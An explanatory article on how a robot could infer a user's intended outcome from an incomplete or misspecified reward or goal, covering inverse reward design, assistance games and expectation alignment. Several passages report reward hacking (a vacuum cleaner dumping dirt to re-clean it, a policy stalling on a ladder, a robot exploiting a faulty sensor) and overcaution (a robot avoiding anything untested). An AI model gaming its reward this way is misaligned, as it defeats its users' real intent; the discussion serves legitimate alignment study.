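# Inferring what a user intended from an incomplete objective

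## The gap between what a user asks for and what a user expects

People who give a machine a task seldom state everything they want. They name a goal, write a scoring rule or type an instruction, and expect the machine to carry it out roughly as they imagine. If they are wrong about how it will act, the machine can do exactly what they specified and still disappoint them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study how a machine could infer the outcome its user had in mind from such an incomplete objective, and what it would need to learn about the user's beliefs and reasoning to do so. They usually call the machine a robot, even when it is only software.

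*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a kitchen robot for a cup of tea. The shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, so the robot makes tea with the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user had been hoping for good leaves, and either forgot to mention quality or never considered that the robot might use anything else. Suppose the user also tells the robot to fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot cannot follow these instructions because it cannot climb ladders, which the user does not know. The instructions are still useful because they describe a result the user would be happy with, and the robot may be able to reach the good leaves some other way.

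### From wish to outcome

The *intent* is what the user wants, including the part left unsaid, and the *specified objective* is what the user actually says. A user who wants a decent cup of tea uses their beliefs about the robot and the kitchen to predict what the robot would do if told to make tea. The user finds the prediction acceptable and gives that order. The robot then plans with its own description of the kitchen and its abilities, and the plan produces an outcome. Because the user has checked the order only against an imagined robot, a mistake may stay hidden until the tea arrives. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) traces the same steps for users who write numerical rewards instead of naming goals.

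The user simply left out the leaf quality. People leave things out because a complete list would be long and because some possibilities seem too unlikely to be worth ruling out. A user who thinks a robot cannot jump onto the table will not forbid it.

A user's false beliefs can also make an objective fail, even when the user leaves nothing out. In an example from *Expectation Alignment*, a robot faces two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor mixes up the switches and writes a reward for pressing the wrong one. The robot could easily have reached the safe state the supervisor intended, but the reward leads it to the unsafe one.

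A robot's appearance and surroundings heavily influence what people expect it to be able to do, according to *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025). In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025), some participants said the robot's real skills did not match their expectations, which made it hard to judge how much it understood. Software agents raise the same problem. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had 31 people think aloud while using two AI agents and identified five usability barriers, including a mismatch between the user's mental model and the agent.

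A user can also have the facts right and reason badly from them. For example, a designer might reward a robot vacuum cleaner each time it cleans up dirt, without realizing that the best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this example from a well-known AI textbook.

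Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes the subtler error of rewarding a means as if it were the end. A task might have a valuable final state, a halfway state that costs one point per step, and an ordinary state where the robot spends a long time after each success. The designer knows that the halfway state leads to the final state and gives it a small reward of its own, such as a twentieth of the final state's reward. If the wait after each success is long enough, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the halfway state. Its true score is minus one per step, the worst the task allows. Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers trained a policy on people's choices between short stretches of play, and it stalled at the top of the ladder.

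Last, a user can make a slip in writing the objective down, such as a bug in the code that computes the reward. *Expectation Alignment* sets these slips aside, but cites earlier work by Booth and colleagues that found badly specified rewards to be common even without them. It seems right to treat slips separately, because a plus sign typed for a minus isn't evidence of what the user believes, and a robot that treated it as evidence would be misled.

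### States, rewards and goals

A robot needs a formal description of its task to compute with any of this. A *state* is one way the world can be, and an *action* is something the robot can do. The switch problem has three states (the start and the two end states) and two actions, one per switch.

A *Markov decision process* adds the rest of what a planner needs. Its transition function gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and its reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. It also has a starting state and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* says which action to take in each state. With the switches, the robot has a choice in only one state, so "press the left one" is a complete policy. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward, and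 more than one policy can be optimal.

*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. If the vacuum cleaner cleans once and stops, it earns 1. If it alternates between cleaning and dumping the dirt forever, it earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or about 5.3.

The *occupancy frequency* of a state measures how often a policy brings the robot there, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a robot starts in the hall, moves to the kitchen and stays there. The hall gets a weight of 1 for the visit at the start, and the kitchen gets 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9. Dividing these weights by their total of 10 gives frequencies of 0.1 and 0.9. The policy's value is the sum of each state's undivided weight times its reward, so if the robot earns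 1 per step in the kitchen and nothing in the hall, the value is 9. A room the robot never enters has a frequency of zero, so a user's wish that it "stay out of the nursery" can be written as a requirement that the nursery's frequency be zero.

Rewards are one way to state an objective. Another is a *goal*, which lists conditions that must hold at the end, with no numbers attached. Planning researchers build goals out of *fluents*, facts that are true or false in a given state. Three fluents are enough for the tea story: the tea is made, the leaves are good, and the robot used the ladder. Together they give eight possible states. The spoken goal, that the tea is made, holds in four of them, and in two of those four the leaves are poor. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true or false. A *plan* is a sequence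 of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds.

People seem to specify goals better than rewards. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite psychological evidence that people plan in goals and subgoals, and experiments in which people wrote poor reward functions. Some rewards are easy to write. In chess, as Van Roy notes, it is enough to give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. But even a very simple goal can fail, as the tea request did. Stating goals instead of rewards removes some errors, but it doesn't change what the user believes about the robot.

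### Two models of the same robot

A user's picture of a robot can have the same form as the robot's own description of its actions. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. A user who wants a block moved expects the robot to pick it up, move, and put it down. The robot's plan adds a tuck before the move, which looks pointless to someone who doesn't know the reason. A tucked arm is a precondition for moving in the *robot's model*, but not in the *user's model*, which is what the user believes about the robot and its surroundings. The formal work generally takes the robot's model as true.

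*MindPower* (2025) defines *theory of mind*, a term from psychology, as the ability to infer others' beliefs, desires and intentions and to use them to predict and guide actions. In the tea story, the user applies theory of mind in believing that the robot can climb. A robot that records this belief has a model of what the user believes about it. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, stress that the robot's own model differs in kind from the user's model of the robot. The robot can carry out plans that are valid in its own model, whereas the user's model describes what the user expects and may contain plans that no robot in the house could follow. The robot usually has only an estimate of the user's model.

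### Choices that are only roughly rational

To learn anything from what users say or do, a robot needs some assumption about how their behaviour depends on what they want. Perfect rationality is too strong, since people get tired, misread things and change their minds. The usual substitute is *noisy-rational choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely but never certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set it out as a general way of reading human behaviour. When a person picks among options with values v₁, v₂ and so on, the probability of option i is

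P(i) = exp(β·vᵢ) / [exp(β·v₁) + exp(β·v₂) + …]

The number β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. If good leaves are worth 2 to the user and poor leaves 1, then at β = 1 the user picks the good leaves with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. At β = 3 the probability is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³), or about 0.95. At β = 0 the user is equally likely to pick either, and as β increases, the probability of picking the good leaves approaches 1.

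A robot can also use the formula to infer a user's preferences from their choices. Suppose it knows that the user values one kind of leaf at 2 and the other at 1, but thinks each kind is equally likely to be the preferred one. It then sees the user take the good leaves. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user prefers them rises from one half to 0.73 if β is 1, and to 0.95 if β is 3. The choice is stronger evidence when β is higher because a more careful user is less likely to take the leaves they value less.

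Jeon and colleagues derive the rule from the idea of a person who settles for a good enough option, and note that it is widely used in psychology and economics as well as AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative, the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which people choose the best option but their sense of each option's value fluctuates. Another criticism is that most methods fix β at one number. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be.

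But no setting of β can account for a false belief. A user who thinks the robot can climb will recommend the ladder, and a higher β only makes that recommendation more predictable. If the robot computes the values from its own model, in which the ladder plan is useless, the recommendation looks like a mistake. If the robot computes them from the user's model, the recommendation is sensible and good evidence of what the user wants.

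### Why "is that all you want?" does not work

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue in *Goal Alignment* that the simplest approach, asking users whether the stated goal is all they need, is bound to fail. Users often leave something out of a goal because of what they take for granted about the task. Someone ordering tea doesn't specify that it should be made with water, because they don't imagine it being made any other way. If asked whether there is anything else, they will honestly say no.

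The same user can easily answer a question that names the possibility, such as whether it would matter if the tea were made without water. Van Roy makes a similar point about King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food. The genie in this version could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" Midas might well have said yes to the first question, but the second mentions the consequence he had overlooked.

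There is a question to ask by name about every fluent that might matter, which is far too many for a user who just wants tea, so the robot needs some way to pick the few worth asking. It also can't ask about something it has no fluent for, such as leaf quality if its model leaves that out. *Goal Alignment* assumes that the user and robot share the same fluents, and that the user answers every such question correctly. The second assumption seems optimistic for questions about things the user has never thought about before.

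### Where the question came from

Wiener (1960) raised this worry before most of the technology existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he recalled tales that assume "the agencies of magic are literal-minded", such as the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps carrying water until he nearly drowns. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. Wiener wrote that one must expect unsatisfactory results when communication about a shared purpose is incomplete.

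The problem is now called *value alignment*. In an essay for Edge, Stuart Russell called for research on it, arguing that a machine that is superb at maximising can still make stupid decisions if what it maximises does not match human values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then formalised the problem as a game in which a person and a robot earn the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. Inverse reward design followed in 2017, treating a written reward as evidence about the true one.

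Meanwhile, planning researchers had become interested in people's mental models of robots because they wanted robots that could explain themselves. Chakraborti and colleagues had the robot look for a small set of corrections to the user's model that would make its plan look reasonable. In related work, the robot changed its behaviour to fit what the user expected to see. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead used the mismatch between the user's model and the robot's own to reconstruct what the user had expected. The robot then has to deliver that outcome using actions it can actually perform.

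## Treating the stated reward as evidence about the true one

A reward that works in the environments its designer had in mind can fail in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards the robot for getting there quickly and staying off the grass, and the robot does well on a map with those two terrains. Then it comes across lava. Her code has to return some reward for lava, but she never chose that value, and a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in.

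Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the map she wrote it for. People interpret speech in a similar way. If someone says some apples are red, listeners usually conclude that others aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The robot likewise considers what else Alice could have written, and works out which goals would make her actual choice a good one.

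### Comparing the rewards Alice could have written

The robot starts with a model of Alice's map, a set of rewards she could have written, and a prediction of how it would behave on that map under each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates this set-up. The robot has the stated reward, the alternatives and the behaviour they lead to, while the designer knows the true reward only implicitly.

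Each route has features, such as how many cells of dirt or grass it crosses. A reward is a list of weights, one per feature, and a route earns the sum of its features times their weights. Write w for the true weights, w̃ for the stated ones, and φ(w̃) for the average features of the routes the robot would take on Alice's map if it followed w̃. Then w·φ(w̃) is the true value Alice gets from stating w̃, and the probability that she states it is

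P(w̃ | w) = exp(β·w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

This is noisy-rational choice again, with whole reward functions as the options, and β measures how good Alice is at designing them. The normalising term Z(w) is the sum of exp(β·w·φ(v)) over every reward v she could have written, or an integral if there are infinitely many. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β·w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

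Here P(w) is the probability the robot gave to w before it saw Alice's reward, and Z(w) compares her choice with the alternatives. Without Z(w), the robot would favour any w that scores every route highly, even if that w didn't explain why she chose this reward over another.

### A map with no lava

Suppose Alice's map has two routes to the target, one over three cells of dirt and the other over three cells of grass. She chooses between two rewards. Both give −1 per cell of dirt and −1 per cell of any terrain she hasn't thought of, which includes lava. One gives −2 per cell of grass and the other gives 0. She picks the one with −2, so the robot takes the dirt route.

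The robot is sure that dirt is worth −1. It considers two true weights for grass, −2 and 0, and three for lava, −11, −1 and +9, and starts with all the combinations equally likely. The dirt route is worth −3 whatever grass is worth, so with β = 1 the numerator is always e⁻³, about 0.05, and the two grass cases differ only in Z. If grass is worth −2, the reward Alice turned down would have led to a route worth −6, so Z is e⁻³ + e⁻⁶ and the probability of her choice is 0.95. If grass is worth 0, the reward she turned down would have led to a route worth 0, so Z is e⁻³ + 1 and the probability of her choice is only 0.05. The robot's probability that grass is worth −2 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

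No route on Alice's map crosses lava, so the formula multiplies lava's weight by zero, and each of the weight's three possible values keeps its probability of one third. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety*, a report on the NIPS 2017 conference, describes this as treating lava-avoiding, lava-indifferent and lava-seeking rewards as equally likely, though they are equally likely here only because they started with equal probabilities.

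Awkwardly, even if Alice had thought of lava and written −11 for it as a warning, a robot using this formula would learn nothing from that number unless her map included some lava.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The robot now has to cross a new map. The direct route is one cell of dirt, one of lava and another of dirt, and a detour crosses five cells of dirt.

| True weight of lava | Direct route | Detour |
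|---|---|---|
| −11 | −13 | −5 |
| −1 | −3 | −5 |
| +9 | +7 | −5 |
| Average | −3 | −5 |
| Worst case | −13 | −5 |

A robot that follows the stated reward drives through the lava, because −3 is better than −5. So does a robot that maximises the average over the possible rewards. Averaging amounts to planning with a single average reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, so the robot's uncertainty about lava has no effect. They have the robot sample a set of weights w₁, w₂ and so on from its posterior, and choose the route ξ that maximises

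min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

In words, it takes the route whose worst score under any sampled reward is highest. That is the detour.

They also tried a stricter version that takes the worst reward separately at each step, so that one sampled reward can penalize lava and another can penalize grass. This version was substantially more robust in preliminary tests. They guess that this is because each sample then needs to capture the worst case for only one terrain, instead of every terrain at once.

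Worst-case planning also needs a common reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If the designers happen to encode one of two actions with all its features at zero, that action scores zero under every sampled reward, so the robot picks it unless the other action is better under all of them. The lava example avoids this problem because every candidate reward agrees about dirt. For the general case, the researchers tried three reference points: the starting state, the average features from the training map, and a term that reflects all the available routes. With the starting state as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The training average worked best, which the researchers attributed to the test maps being so similar to the training maps.

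### The Lavaland experiments

*Inverse Reward Design* tests this in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper compares how often a robot that took the stated reward literally touched lava with how often robots that used inverse reward design and cautious planning did, measured as a share of runs.

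In the two simpler versions, the robot had a direct indicator for each terrain, and the researchers picked the stated reward at random. One version tested for side effects by putting lava only on the test maps. The other tested for *reward hacking*, in which a robot scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

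In two harder versions, the researchers removed the indicators. Each cell instead produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. The rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted the reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and based the reward on the labels.

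Inverse reward design substantially reduced contact with lava in the simpler versions. It did about as well with raw numbers, even though the robot had no feature for lava. The classifier version was much harder for every robot. The classifier had no label for lava and had a fair chance of calling at least one lava cell a target.

These results are encouraging, given that the robot had no prior knowledge of lava, but the maps were small and no human designers took part. The method also takes a lot of computation, because Z(w) covers every reward Alice could have written, and finding the behaviour for each one means solving a planning problem. The researchers used two shortcuts. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards. In the other, the robot works out what it would do on the training map under the stated reward, pretends that it watched Alice do the same thing β times, and infers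 her reward from those imaginary demonstrations. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and algorithms for it already existed.

### When nobody writes a reward down

The *assistance game* is the shared-reward game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed a year earlier as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The robot has to learn the reward from what the person does. A number or list of numbers, θ, determines the reward, and the robot starts out knowing only how likely each θ is. At every step, both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. The robot should learn what the person wants without coming to want it for itself. If it sees someone making coffee every morning, for example, it should learn to get them coffee.

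Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task well while the robot watches. In the assistance game, the person also has a reason to teach. In the paper's small example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then the robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. With θ at 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples, so an expert working alone would make two of them and earn 1.02. A robot that sees this would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they earn 0.02 less from their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more. At the best equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an expert working alone would do so only when θ is 1/2.

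The researchers then simulated people demonstrating routes on a grid to a robot that used inverse reinforcement learning, with 500 random rewards and either 3 or 10 features. The robot estimated the reward more accurately and behaved better when the demonstrator chose informative routes than when the demonstrator simply maximized reward (F > 962, p < 0.0001 on all three measures). The reward-maximizing demonstrator typically went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the informative one also visited the second-best spot. The robot did better when it assumed the demonstrator was moderately rational. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it assumed perfect behaviour, too many different rewards predicted the same route.

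Inverse reward design therefore uses as evidence a reward that someone wrote and the map they wrote it for, while the assistance game uses a person's actions, including ones that make sense only as teaching.

They also disagree about how to handle the remaining uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once the teaching is over, a robot in the assistance game does best by maximising reward for the average θ. On the lava map, that robot drives through the lava. This is the right choice if the robot's probabilities are right, because lava that was as likely to be worth +9 as −11 would be a fair gamble. But those probabilities only reflected ignorance about lava. A robot that started out thinking unfamiliar terrain is more often harmful than wonderful would take the detour without any worst-case rule. Cautious planning is partly a substitute for such background knowledge.

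### What the robot takes for granted

Inverse reward design assumes that there is one true reward. It also assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind, but designers rarely write this down. If Alice tested her reward on lava and the robot doesn't know it, the robot will distrust a weight she meant. If the robot wrongly believes that her map had lava, it may treat a weight she never thought about as a deliberate choice.

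The assumption that matters most for mistaken users is that the designer correctly foresees what the robot will do in that environment, apart from random noise, which the supervisor who mixed up the two switches failed to do. If the robot applies the formula using its own, correct model of the switches, it finds that the stated reward leads to the unsafe state and concludes that the supervisor probably wants that state. If it uses the supervisor's mistaken model, it reaches the right conclusion, but it needs to know what the supervisor believes. Mechergui and Sreedharan, who later tested their own method against a simplified form of inverse reward design, also showed that one reward may not work for both models. The assistance game has the same limitation. It assumes both players know what every action does, so it can't represent a user who wrongly believes that a robot can climb ladders.

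Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors is simple and leaves out systematic bias. They also note that the true reward has to be close to something the robot can represent. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, no weighted sum of those values would probably match what Alice wants.

### Too much caution

A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't test will avoid good things as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which a cautious robot would drive around as it would lava. Such a robot might not get much done in a real house, where something is always new.

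More evidence reduces the problem. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the robot infers one reward that would explain them all. People found this faster and easier than tuning a single reward to work everywhere, and the results were better. The benefit was greatest when the separate problems were simpler than the whole. With this method, Alice could write one more reward for a map with lava without rebalancing the dirt and grass.

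Extra evidence can also conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, imagine another Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. The usual Bayesian approach multiplies the probabilities from the two sources. But if one source is confidently wrong, every possible reward gets a very low probability from at least one source, and rescaling the tiny products to sum to one can produce nonsense.

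Their method, multitask inverse reward design, mixes behaviour instead. It simulates some routes from a robot following the first reward and some from a robot following the second, then finds a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of rewards. If both original rewards make the robot use soap when it washes up, every reward in the range does too, so the robot doesn't need to ask. They also proved that following any reward in the range is never worse, by the user's true reward, than following the worse of the two originals.

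The robot then plans less cautiously than it would under the worst-case rule. For each possible reward, it calculates how much future value an action would destroy compared with doing nothing. It subtracts the average of these losses, multiplied by a weight, from the action's score. It can start on a risky plan and stop just before the step that closes off other options.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested two ways of combining conflicting rewards in a simulated kitchen, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. If the two rewards cover what the user might want, the robot should make dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. If each rating could be wrong separately, it should save the flour, since the strong ratings for cake and toast might both be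 mistakes. The original method makes the dough, while a variant that mixes the rewards feature by feature saves the flour. Neither choice is wrong, but more protection against mistakes in the rewards means less useful work gets done. The kitchen was tiny, and each sampled reward requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which may be too slow for realistic settings.

### Filling the gaps with common sense

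By 2026, researchers could use language models to supply some of the background knowledge that the Lavaland robot lacked. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that has learned from demonstrations to pack a paintbrush for an art class and then finds modelling clay on the table. A reward fitted to paintbrushes gives clay an arbitrary score, much as Alice's code did for lava.

GIFT gives a language model descriptions of the person's demonstrations and of ordinary routes the person didn't prefer, then asks what goal explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the model matches each one to a training object that serves the same role in that goal, or labels it a distractor. If it matches clay to a paintbrush, the robot scores its plan with the old reward as if the clay were a paintbrush. The same clay would be a distractor if the goal were to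 set aside painting supplies.

The tests covered four tabletop tasks with a simulated arm: carrying a mug, sweeping up around a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. They used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. For each scene the researchers took 250 trajectories, paired them, and checked how often the reward was higher for the one the person would prefer. They compared GIFT with matching by appearance, matching by the wording of descriptions, and a language model that matched objects without first inferring the goal. GIFT was 20% better than the next best method on the backpack and drawer tasks and 7% better on the other two. Matching by appearance or wording led to predictable errors, such as counting a toothbrush as similar to a paintbrush and a paper ring as similar to a diamond one. A physical Franka arm also favoured the right unfamiliar objects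 in two of the tasks.

The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models might well match objects better. A larger worry is that GIFT commits to its guess about the goal, which may be too broad or too narrow. Amin and colleagues say it doesn't yet measure its confidence or hold back when unsure. The paper includes a bound on the scoring error, which is small when the matched objects really are similar for the user's purposes. But the bound relies on a graded measure of similarity, while the system they built only decides whether an object matches. GIFT can use a pot of gold that the Lavaland robot would avoid, but it lacks that robot's protection against lava.

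### Asking about what the person neglected

A robot can also be unsure about something that was there all along, because the person teaching it wasn't paying attention to that thing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen. The person keeps the knife well away from the stove but is careless about how close it gets to people. An ordinary learner would take this carelessness as evidence that distance from people doesn't matter much.

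The robot first divides the features into three groups: those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to a banana. It identifies the neglected features from the variation in the demonstrations and the irrelevant ones with a language model. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and discards what the demonstrations suggested about the neglected ones. Then it shows the person pairs of trajectories, chosen to give as much information as possible, and asks which they prefer. Because nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the pairs tend to differ in exactly those. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

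In two simulated scenes with 20 combinations of neglected features, this robot performed 13.0% better than a standard preference learner after 5 questions and 11.3% better after 10. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after 4 questions, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that only dealt with the irrelevant features did less well, so much of the gain seems to come from discarding misleading evidence.

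Twelve people then answered questions for a robot carrying coffee, with and without the new starting beliefs and with and without the explanations. Both changes improved what the robot learned after 10 questions (F(1,11) = 126.68 and 71.92, both p < 0.001), and using them together helped more than the sum of their separate gains. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and, with the standard starting beliefs, cut perceived workload from 24.7 to 17.6 on a 100-point scale. The researchers gave this robot a correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, the robot had to work out the list itself, and mistakes in the list reduced its early performance.

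The researchers also ran the learned routes on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. After 10 questions, the standard learner still took the knife much closer to the cat if the demonstrations had neglected the cat, while the new method kept the knife clear of it.

But if people look only at the feature mentioned in the robot's explanation, the robot can't learn from their answers how to weigh it against the others. In simulation, a standard learner with explanations ended up worse than one without them. Some participants noticed the same difficulty. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to balance everything themselves. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't yet tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

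## When a reward goes wrong because the user misjudges the robot

The methods so far look for one reward that captures what the user wants. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework, *expectation alignment*, the user instead has expectations about what will happen and writes a reward to get the robot to meet them. The reward can then be right for the robot the user imagines and still fail on the real one. In an earlier version of the paper, *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024) point out that previous work on bad rewards had never said explicitly what makes a reward bad.

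### What counts as a misspecified reward

The supervisor with the two switches can illustrate most of the definitions. The supervisor wants the robot to end up in the safe state and believes the left switch leads there, but the right one does.

An *expectation element* is a limit on how often the robot visits some group of states. It has the form

e = ⟨Sₑ, O, k⟩

where Sₑ is the group of states, O is one of the signs <, >, ≤, ≥ and =, and k is a number from 0 to 1. The supervisor has two elements, ⟨{safe}, >, 0⟩ and ⟨{unsafe}, =, 0⟩. A user's elements together make up the *expectation set*, Eᴴ, where H stands for human.

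A policy *satisfies* an element if the occupancy frequencies of the states in the group add up to a number that stands in the right relation to k. For the sign ≤, this means

Σ x(s) ≤ k, summed over every state s in Sₑ

where x(s) is the occupancy frequency of s. These frequencies depend on what the actions do, so a policy can satisfy an element in one model and not in another. Pressing the left switch satisfies both of the supervisor's elements in the user's model, Dᴴ, and neither of them in the robot's model, Dᴿ.

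Sreedharan and Mechergui chose occupancy frequencies because these extend the idea of a goal to places the robot passes through on the way and to events that happen only with some probability. They don't assume that people think in these numbers. If a user also cares about the order of events, the robot can handle that by adding to each state a record of where it has already been.

The limits make sense only for frequencies that add up to 1, but the paper's planning equations use the undivided weights, which add up to 10 if the discount factor is 0.9. This mismatch causes no problem when k is zero, as it is in all of the paper's experiments.

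The *planning function*, Pᴴ, takes a model and a reward and returns the policies that the user believes the robot might choose. These may be the optimal policies, but the user can also mispredict what the robot will do. For example, the designer who rewarded the vacuum cleaner for each clean-up expected it to sweep the room once.

A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy the user thinks it could lead to would satisfy every expectation in the user's model. In symbols, every policy in Pᴴ(Dᴴ, R) satisfies every e in Eᴴ, as judged in Dᴴ. A user makes this check, more or less consciously, before handing over a reward.

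A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if, in the robot's model, some optimal policy for that reward breaks at least one expectation. One such policy is enough, even if other optimal policies meet every expectation, because the reward does not favor those policies over it.

By this definition, the supervisor's reward for pressing the left switch is misspecified. So is the reward for cleaning up dirt, if the designer expects the room to stay clean. Sreedharan and Mechergui add that even a user who predicts the right policy can misjudge whether it meets their expectations, because people are bad at handling probabilities. Someone who assumes each action will have its most likely result could overlook an unlikely path into a forbidden state.

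An *expectation-aligned policy* satisfies all of the user's expectations, Eᴴ, in the robot's model. It doesn't have to score well on the reward the user wrote, which serves only as evidence of those expectations. The robot must find an expectation-aligned policy if one exists and recognise when none does. For example, if the user expects a vacuum cleaner to clean the upstairs rooms and it can't climb stairs, it can't meet that expectation, however well it infers the intended reward.

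The definition is all or nothing, so it doesn't rank two policies that both meet the user's expectations. Unless those expectations cover speed, a robot that takes two hours to make the tea counts as just as well aligned as one that takes five minutes.

The two models must also describe the same situations. For simplicity, the framework gives them the same states and starting point, though it also works when the user's model is less detailed. If the user thinks only of "tea made", the robot can group its states for tea with good leaves and tea with poor leaves under that description. No expectation in the set can then distinguish good leaves from poor ones.

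### One reward for two models

The framework's first theorem is that for some pairs of models and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified, meaning that no reward that satisfies the user in the user's model also works in the robot's. This holds even if the user correctly predicts that the robot will choose an optimal policy for the model they have in mind.

The theorem is trivially true if the robot can't meet the expectations at all, because then every reward fails. An interesting proof needs an example in which the robot can meet the expectations in both models, but not with the same reward.

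The paper uses the two switches as an example. A good reward has to make the robot press the left switch in the supervisor's model and the right switch in the robot's model. If only presses receive rewards, the left press must have both a higher and a lower reward than the right press, which is impossible.

But the supervisor could reward the safe state itself, giving the robot 1 for being there and 0 otherwise. The supervisor predicts that the robot will reach the safe state by pressing the left switch, but the real robot reaches it by pressing the right one. The same reward succeeds in both models, so the example doesn't prove the theorem for rewards of this kind, the kind the paper uses in its experiments.

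Giving the robot no actions in the end states would exclude this reward, because the paper's formal definitions attach rewards to actions taken in states. But the paper also counts visits to a state by adding up the actions taken there, so the safe state would never count as visited and the robot could not meet the supervisor's expectation.

The earlier version sketches a different proof, in which the user wants the robot to visit some set of states, but in each model part of the set is dangerous because the robot may slip from it into a forbidden state. The part that is dangerous in the user's model is safe in the robot's, and vice versa. This proof has the same weakness, because a reward of 1 for every wanted state and a large enough penalty for every forbidden one sends the robot to the safe part in either model. If a user wants only that the robot reach at least one good state and never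 enter a bad one, such a reward works in any two finite models where the robot can do this.

### An example that does work

The theorem is still true, and an example that isn't in the paper proves it. Every night a robot heads back to its charger by route A or route B. It either gets stuck until morning, in the hall (a) or the kitchen (b), or reaches the charger (c). One person sleeps next to the hall and another next to the kitchen, and each will put up with the noise on at most one night in five. The user therefore wants the chances of ending in a and in b to be at most 20% each.

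| | Ends in a | Ends in b | Ends in c | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's model, route A | 10% | 20% | 70% | yes |
| User's model, route B | 30% | 0% | 70% | no |
| Robot's model, route A | 0% | 30% | 70% | no |
| Robot's model, route B | 20% | 10% | 70% | yes |

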